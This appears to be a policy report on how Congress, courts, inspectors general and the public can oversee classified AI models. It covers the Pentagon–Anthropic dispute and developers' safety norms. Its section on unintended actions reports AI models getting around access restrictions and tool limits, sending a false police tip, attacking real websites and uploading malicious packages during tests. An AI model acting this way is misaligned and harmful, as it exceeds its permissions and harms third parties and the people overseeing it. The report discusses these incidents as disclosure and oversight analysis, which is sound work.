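Outsiders can ask about a classified model only if they know that something like it exists. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers regularly disclose what their internal models can do, what staff use them for, what safeguards apply and who is in charge of them. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get details such as how much human review the models' changes to training code receive. Developers would report scores on a few standard tests after each major update, or every 90 days if that came sooner.

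California and the EU already require some reporting on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues note that the rules do not specify what developers should disclose. They concede that some details would help competitors, and suggest disclosing those later or only to regulators. Embarrassment is harder to deal with, since a company that admits to leaving its models unsupervised for days will attract criticism however carefully it words the summary.

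METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, with the companies taking part voluntarily. In a later progress report, METR (2026) wrote that its deeper access had let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. It also argued that regular reviews of a company are more promising than a review of one model at its public launch. Regular reviews suit the classified route better because a model that goes straight to an agency never has a public launch.

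One item on Charnock and colleagues' list might reveal a secret handover. They propose that each developer report what share of its internal computing goes to models used for its own research and operations. If a company trained an agency's exclusive model in the company's own data centres and first used it for such work, the reports could show a large new model that never went on sale. A regulator could then ask what had happened to it, but the company might be unable to answer, and the reports would not cover the agency's use of the model.

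## What Congress, courts and the public can see

An agency can turn away an independent tester, but it has legal duties to congressional committees, inspectors general and judges, who can all learn something about a classified AI system. They often can't tell the public what they learn, and they usually depend on someone inside the agency to tell them the system exists.

### Congressional committees

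The intelligence committees of the House and Senate have the broadest right to know. The law requires the president to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The Pentagon must report on special access programmes to the defence committees every year and give them 30 days' notice before starting a new one. The Secretary of Defense can waive the full report for the most sensitive programmes and tell only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee.

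A congressional committee could ask which model an agency runs, who tested it and what went wrong. It can subpoena officials and companies, and Congress can cut off funding. But the Justice Department rarely prosecutes officials who defy a subpoena, and lawsuits over subpoenas can last for years. The majority party also controls hearings. In June 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had to ask its Republican chairman to call administration officials to a hearing on AI policy (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

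Export control law gives the minority more power, because it lets the senior minority member of a relevant committee, as well as the chair, demand information. Warren and Gregory Meeks used this right to ask about the sale of advanced AI chips to China (Congressman Meeks's office, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute*, 2025). The right could cover the Commerce Department's June order on Fable 5, but not a model that an intelligence agency runs. The courts have not settled whether minority members can sue when officials refuse.

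Senators can also question the developers. In March 2026 Senator Warner's office (2026) wrote to AI companies to ask about testing related to surveillance of Americans and whether their contracts required a human to supervise autonomous weapons. A company can answer such questions about its commercial model, but can't include classified test results in its reply.

### Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office

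An inspector general investigates an agency from inside, with cleared staff and a right to read its records. The inspector general could check a classified model's logs against the rules for its use, and subpoena documents from the developer. The Secretary of Defense and the heads of some intelligence agencies can stop an investigation on national security grounds, but Congress must be told.

Inspectors general also depend on the president, who can remove them. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17, including the one at the Defense Department. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress proper notice, but she did not reinstate them.

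The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and has auditors with security clearances who examine secret weapons programmes. It can sue an agency for records, but not for records of activities the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It could therefore audit the Pentagon's purchase of a classified model more easily than the NSA's use of one.

### Courts and the state secrets privilege

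In October 1948 an Air Force bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed near Waycross, Georgia. Three civilian engineers were among the dead. Their widows sued the government and asked for the accident report, which the Air Force refused to show even to the judge. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court sided with the Air Force by six votes to three and set the rules for what lawyers call the state secrets privilege:

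1. The head of the department must consider the matter personally and claim the privilege formally.
2. The judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets.
3. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should look at the claim. But the judge should not insist on reading the evidence if the danger is clear without it.
4. If the evidence does contain military secrets, the other side can't have it, however badly it needs it.

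The widows settled. When the report came to light around 2000, it described poor maintenance and gave no details of the secret equipment. An appeals court still refused to reopen the case, because officials in 1953 could reasonably have thought that details about the aircraft were sensitive.

Someone who believed a classified model had wrongly put him on a watch list would need to see the analyst's prompts and the model's output. If the government withheld both, he might lose a case he deserved to win. Suing the developer might not help, since the government can claim the state secrets privilege even in a suit between private parties. A leak does not necessarily defeat the privilege either. In 2022 the Supreme Court let the government block testimony from two former CIA contractors about a secret prison in Poland, although its location had been public knowledge for years.

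A criminal defendant has more leverage. Under a 1980 law, prosecutors can ask to replace secret evidence with a summary. If the judge decides that the defendant can't get a fair trial without the original, and the government still refuses to hand it over, the judge can dismiss the charge.

### Records requests

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act's first exemption lets agencies withhold properly classified material. A judge may read the records in private to decide whether the exemption applies, but usually accepts a detailed sworn statement from the agency instead. If admitting that a record exists would reveal a secret, the agency can refuse to say whether it has one. A request for the test results of a secret model might well get that reply. The act doesn't cover private companies, so people generally can't use it to get test results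 that only the developer holds.

Lawsuits seeking government records work better when secrecy doesn't rest on classification. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the president. The commission held no public plenary or working group meetings in its first year, according to EPIC, which sued it. A federal judge ruled that the commission had to follow open-records and open-meetings laws.

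### Whistleblowers

People who work with a classified model can lawfully report a serious problem to someone entitled to hear it. Under a 1998 law, intelligence staff and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible. The committees learned of its existence from the inspector general.

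Agencies are not allowed to punish employees for such reports, for instance by revoking a clearance, but this protection does not cover giving secrets to a newspaper. An employee who is punished anyway generally has to appeal inside the government rather than to a court.

California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers who report a catastrophic risk to state or federal authorities. It can't authorise them to share classified information. It also excludes lawful federal activity, so it would probably do little to help an engineer who objected to an agency's lawful use of a model.

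### The telephone records programme

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records included the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. From 2006 it did so under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and at that time heard almost exclusively from the government. The orders relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain records "relevant" to an investigation. The government argued that everyone's call records were relevant because some of them would lead to terrorists.

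| Who, before June 2013 | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court | The programme and its rules | Renewed it more than 30 times without writing an opinion to explain why it was legal |
| Intelligence committees | Regular secret briefings | Mostly supported it; two senators warned publicly of a secret interpretation of the law but could not describe it |
| Other members of Congress | A classified summary, if they went to read it; in 2011 the House committee did not pass it on to all members | Renewed section 215 in 2010 and 2011 |
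| Telephone companies | The orders they received, which they had to keep secret | None challenged the bulk orders |
| The public | A 2006 newspaper report that officials would not confirm | Sued, without success |

In February 2013 the Supreme Court voted five to four to throw out a challenge to a different surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government was likely to intercept their messages. That June Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked an order requiring a Verizon company to hand over its call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer of that company, so it could show that the programme affected it, and sued.

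A federal appeals court ruled unanimously in May 2015 that section 215 had never authorised the programme. The surveillance court had applied the same statute for seven years before the leak without hearing a lawyer argue against the government.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body whose members can see classified information, had reviewed the programme in January 2014. Three of its five members found that the programme lacked an adequate legal basis. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The board lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democratic members.

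### A secret programme that a judge corrected

The same secret court forced changes to another NSA programme before anyone leaked it. The agency was collecting foreigners' internet messages from cables inside the United States. In May 2011 the government admitted to the court that its equipment also picked up messages in bundles, and that some of those messages had nothing to do with a target. Judge John Bates wanted to know how many, so NSA staff checked a sample of about 50,000 items by hand. The results implied that the agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year.

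In October 2011 Bates ruled that the NSA's rules for handling the bundles violated both the surveillance statute and the Fourth Amendment. The agency wrote stricter rules, which he approved in November, and in 2012 it deleted the communications it had collected this way under the old rules. The public did not learn of the ruling until August 2013.

Bates succeeded because he had figures to work with and could refuse to renew the programme. He also needed the government to admit its error, and he complained that this was the third time in under three years that it had corrected a substantial misstatement about a major collection programme. No court has to approve an agency's choice of AI model, so no judge can demand similar figures about a classified model before it goes into use.

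### How the checks performed in 2026

Members of Congress had to piece together what the Commerce Department had done to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked for the department's legal authority, technical evaluations and review process (Congressman Liccardo's office, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). To describe the order in their letter, they had to rely on "publicly available accounts" and talks with experts (Congressman Liccardo's office, 2026). Senator Angus King, who sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told CyberScoop that he had not yet seen a full justification either.

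The House Foreign Affairs Committee learned more in July by questioning an official at a public hearing, which revealed the lack of any review by other agencies. S&P Global reports that Kessler, the export bureau's head, would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the order. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was CAISI's job. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order, which is hard to reconcile with calling that path voluntary.

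By November CAISI was a less independent source for Congress. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which calls the centre CAISSI.

Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August about what they called the administration's "unpredictable approach" to frontier AI (Fortune, 2026). They argued that officials who use export powers delegated by Congress must keep it "fully apprised", according to CyberScoop. MeriTalk reported that they also wanted an answer within 30 days and a law to govern the reviews. Two months later, two Democratic senators wanted to know how far industry had influenced the framework's text, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. As of early December, no full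 answer to the House letter or to either Senate letter appears to be public.

Protect Democracy instead used the Freedom of Information Act, asking four agencies for records on 7 August and suing on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of the companies taking part and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws. It does not ask for the classified tests. The *Complaint* also points out that OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face hack within about six weeks, while researchers still couldn't tell whether the government's reviews tested for that kind of failure.

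The first records, 132 pages with almost all of them redacted, arrived within two weeks of the lawsuit. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them beyond the names of two officials involved. The government's complete refusal on 30 October came despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information.

Bot Mutiny lists the government's reasons for withholding all 60 pages, including national security, confidential business information and a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. For the framework itself, the government claimed the exemption for classified material, although a White House official had implied in August that the text was unclassified. Part of the framework may be classified, the official may have been wrong, or someone may have classified the text later, which Executive Order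 13526 allows under stricter conditions.

The list of withheld records shows that the only document the government cited for the framework's legal authority is a draft executive order from 24 May, nine days before the president signed the final version. It also shows that officials drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists, which suggests that AI companies strongly influenced who got early access. No ruling on the exemptions was known by early December. A judge could still read the framework in private and order the government to release some or all of it.

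### Notice, time limits and advance approval

Congress could require agencies to report classified AI systems, as it already does for special access programmes. An agency would have to tell the intelligence or defence committees when it began using a model much more capable than any sold to the public, or one with reduced safeguards. The committees would then know whether the most capable models had begun to move into classified use. But committees were also told about the telephone programme, and most of their members supported it.

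The 2015 reforms dealt with part of that problem. They let the surveillance court appoint outside lawyers with clearances to argue points the government would not. They also require officials to publish as much as they can of the court's important opinions. Congress could give a cleared expert the same role in reviewing classified models.

Time limits make officials come back to Congress, and they help most when members can find out what they are renewing. GOLD EAGLE relies on a law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That protection was due to lapse on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, and Protect Democracy's complaint quotes a senior official who said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. A committee could have refused to renew the protection until it saw the terms. Section 215 also had an expiry date.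 Congress renewed it twice when many members didn't know how the NSA was using it, then used the 2015 deadline to reform it once everyone knew.

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* goes further and proposes that Congress approve risky government systems before agencies use them, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an unlawful order and may fear prosecution if they obey it. An obedient AI system would have no such fear, and could eventually do the work of a whole department. The proposal would work like this:

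1. Congress lists the government activities in which AI could most threaten liberty. Candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home.
2. It bans AI from those activities by default, but exempts narrow systems and the testing and development of new ones.
3. To use anything else, the president sends Congress a detailed proposal covering the model, its safeguards, the test results, the permitted users and the changes that agencies may make later.
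4. Congress negotiates and votes on it as an ordinary bill. It can add an expiry date or reporting duties, and can make the approval void if the agency breaks the conditions.
5. Officials who wilfully break the ban, and suppliers who wilfully help them, face civil and criminal penalties.

A new congressional office would employ technical experts to serve both parties, and would have staff with security clearances and secure computers for examining classified systems. A rule requiring votes on individual programmes would have made Congress vote on the telephone programme itself instead of on a general power to obtain records.

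LawAI concedes that Congress is gridlocked and short of expertise, but thinks that automating the executive branch without more oversight would be disastrous. Even so, either chamber could block a useful system by doing nothing, and a model might be much less capable than the newest ones by the time both had voted. Approving some updates in advance would help, though a new model could behave differently from the one Congress examined. An agency might also keep a system in "testing" for years, but LawAI believes careful drafting could prevent this.

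The candidate activities all concern government power over people inside the United States, so an agency would not need a vote to use a secret model to break foreign codes or design weapons, even if the model were far more capable than anything the public had. Congress could add those uses to the list, but it would then have to debate most of the details in closed session.

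## How secrecy changes safety rules and habits

AI developers do much of their safety work without any statute requiring it, partly because of safety norms, which are practices that developers expect of one another. They limit what customers may do with their models, publish safety test results, and disclose failures.

### What sustains each norm

Developers set limits on use in a usage policy, which customers accept as part of their contract. A developer that drops a limit may lose the trust of customers and staff. If a developer can see how people use its model, it can cut off those who break the rules.

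Developers publish test results largely because their competitors do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for two Claude models reported tests for "reward hacking" (cheating to score well on a task) and, for the first time, a detailed assessment of whether the models showed signs of misaligned behaviour. Once one company publishes such an assessment, customers can ask the others for theirs. State law now requires developers to publish a basic version when they release a model.

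Developers find it harder to keep disclosing failures, because doing so embarrasses them. But victims and journalists often find out anyway, so a developer may prefer to disclose a failure first. Incident-reporting laws cover only the most serious failures.

| Norm | What supports it in public use | What remains in classified use |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Reputation, staff, monitoring, contracts | The contract, though the developer may never learn of a breach |
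| Publishing test results | Competitors' example, customers, state law | The agency's demand for results, and state law unless a federal contract overrides it |
| Disclosing failures | Reputation, victims, journalists, incident laws | Reports to inspectors general and congressional committees |

Reputation and imitation depend on outsiders seeing what a developer does, so secrecy removes most of their effect. An agency can still be a demanding customer, but it may ask for fewer limits.

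### The two limits Anthropic wanted

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use. The department's usage policy for Claude allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these bans technically, and it could not see the department's prompts or the risk scores that the national security version of Claude recorded for them. The bans therefore depended on the department's good faith even before the dispute.

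In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the lawmakers who wrote surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself.

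The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the argument was mainly about who would decide on such uses.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the bans. He was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating it as essential. Amodei refused to accept.

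### The supply-chain designation

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as covering only Claude's use as a direct part of defence contracts.

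The law behind the letter, section 3252 of title 10, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier because an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system. In a four-page memorandum making the case against Anthropic, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation and that it wanted an approval role in military decisions. He later explained that this role referred to an offer in the negotiations, under which the department could call Anthropic for an exception to one of the company's bans.

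Michael also counted two kinds of speech against the company. He wrote that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press and that its leaders had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to it. A supplier that can't see a customer's prompts has few ways to check whether its limits are being followed other than asking questions, and few ways to defend those limits other than complaining publicly. Michael's memorandum gave other suppliers a reason to avoid both.

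### Why the courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had made a parallel designation under another statute, section 4713 of title 41, as the company explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government also did not act as if it feared sabotage. On the morning Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing "we are very close here". Lin also cited news reports that the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos in April.

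The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, two to one. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). It also rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

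The technical findings are easier to reconcile than the rulings. Anthropic can't change a copy of Claude that the Pentagon already has, but it trains the replacement, so it could build in a refusal the Pentagon doesn't want. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before approving it, but they might miss such a change. The two courts drew opposite conclusions about retaliation from much the same events.

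In practice, the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work, while the California ruling blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Axios expected the government to appeal the California ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have decided by early December.

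### Who should decide what is lawful

The government argues that voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws, and a software supplier should not add a veto. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". An officer in combat also can't wait for a company to approve an exception, and the appeals court took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more moderate case. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

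Amodei conceded much of this. He wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and offered to help the department switch suppliers. Lin likewise held that the department could choose any supplier it liked. The court dispute was over whether officials could also punish a company for refusing their terms.

The argument from democracy is strongest when the public can find out what the government considers lawful. A contract allowing "all lawful uses" would have allowed the NSA's telephone records programme for as long as the secret legal interpretation behind it stood. A separate ban on mass surveillance might have given the supplier grounds to object, but a supplier that couldn't see the prompts would have had to learn of the programme some other way first.

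### The terms that other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Anthropic wanted its bans to apply even to lawful uses, whereas OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and relied on existing law, its own safety software and staff with security clearances. Amodei told employees in a memo that these safeguards were "safety theater", and apologised publicly for its tone after it leaked.

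By May, eight companies had agreed to "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, so the norm of raising them was weak from the start. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the appeals ruling leaves contractors less certain what might count as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned in its rehearing petition that companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

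This retreat happened in public under pressure from a very powerful customer, not because of secrecy. Publicity also brought Anthropic allies. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's court record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists supporting briefs from retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. They could not have commented on a contract whose terms were classified.

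### Tests that continue without publication

Testing can continue on a classified network even when publication stops. Before approving a new Claude model, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies gave it prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with answers from earlier models and from people. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests, but it responded to the Pentagon's feedback.

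Such testing may suit the department's needs better than a public report would. But other developers can't copy a good test they never see, and an agency that skips a test faces no public criticism for it.

### Claude's unintended actions

Disclosure of failures had a good test on 9 October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

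- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide and left the name and contact fields empty, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House, notified each agency, and withheld the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

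Another developer could turn each item into a check on its own models. For instance, it could test whether its fetching tool accepts shortened links, or replace live websites with copies during tests. It could also cut off live web access in internal evaluations, which was Anthropic's remedy, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Anthropic's earlier disclosures about cyberattacks gave even more detail. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, and Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. All the faulty tests came from one outside partner. In September, Anthropic published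 a full transcript for other researchers to study. Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also described a new classifier that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

If a copy of Claude on a defence network had tampered with another agency's system in the same way, the White House and the affected agency might still have heard about it, as they did in October. But the public and competing developers would probably not have learned which model was involved, what it did or how the problem was fixed. Other developers hardly need the names that the October report withheld, but they do need the methods, which a classified report would also have withheld. Anthropic might never have found the problem, because it could not have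 searched the Pentagon's prompts as it had searched its own transcripts.

The October report is also evidence that disclosure does not require a public release, since it covers tests and internal use. But Anthropic chose what to include, and outsiders can't tell what it left out.

### How the naval reactor programme stayed safe

Secret organisations can keep strict safety habits. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors at sea since 1955 and keeps their designs classified. It reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a reactor accident.

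A single office, Naval Reactors, is responsible for every Navy reactor from design to disposal. Admiral Hyman Rickover led it until 1982. His successors serve eight-year terms, longer than most military postings, so they usually stay long enough to deal with the results of their decisions.

The office also has its own inspectors. Its representatives in shipyards report to headquarters, not to the shipyard's managers, and separate fleet examiners test crews on board. In 2007 a routine examination of the submarine *Hampton* revealed that sailors had skipped checks on the reactor's water and faked the records. The Navy removed the captain from command.

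Rickover insisted that a named person answer for each task. He interviewed prospective nuclear officers himself, and his successors have done the same. The crew also lives a few metres from the reactor, so their own carelessness endangers them.

The Soviet navy was at least as secretive and had a far worse record. A cooling failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961 killed eight crew members within weeks, and an explosion during refuelling near Vladivostok in 1985 killed ten people. Secrecy therefore can't explain the American record. The American programme was also open to some outside scrutiny. Civilian nuclear regulators reviewed new designs as advisers, auditors from the Government Accountability Office examined its sites, and its ships needed permission from foreign governments to enter their ports.

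The Navy also learned from a failure whose details it kept largely secret. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy introduced much stricter checks on the parts that keep water out and let a submarine surface. It kept most of the inquiry's records from the public until a judge ordered their release in 2020. The Navy could still apply the lessons to every American submarine because it owned all of them.

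### Whether classified AI work has the same supports

No comparable office controls classified AI. Private companies train the models, cloud suppliers run many of them, and each agency decides how to use its own. CAISI has no known power to shut down an agency's copy. A lesson from a secret failure would have to pass from the agency to several competing companies, and no single office would be responsible for sharing it.

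The Pentagon's tests before deployment are a form of technical inspection. Reactor inspectors can measure temperature, pressure and radiation against known limits, but METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk from its models. Models also change much faster than reactors. The California court found that developers can't patch a model like ordinary software, so each new version is a replacement that needs new tests. The June memorandum on national security AI directs agencies to adopt the newest models "without delay", which leaves less time for those tests.

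Responsibility is the closest match on paper, because the same memorandum makes commanders and agency heads answer for how their staff use AI. But an officer may not be able to tell whether a bad answer came from the developer's training, the agency's changes or an analyst's prompt. The person a model wrongly puts on a watch list is also unlikely to have approved its use. An agency could borrow more from the Navy by giving one long-serving official the power to stop any model, with inspectors who report only to that official.
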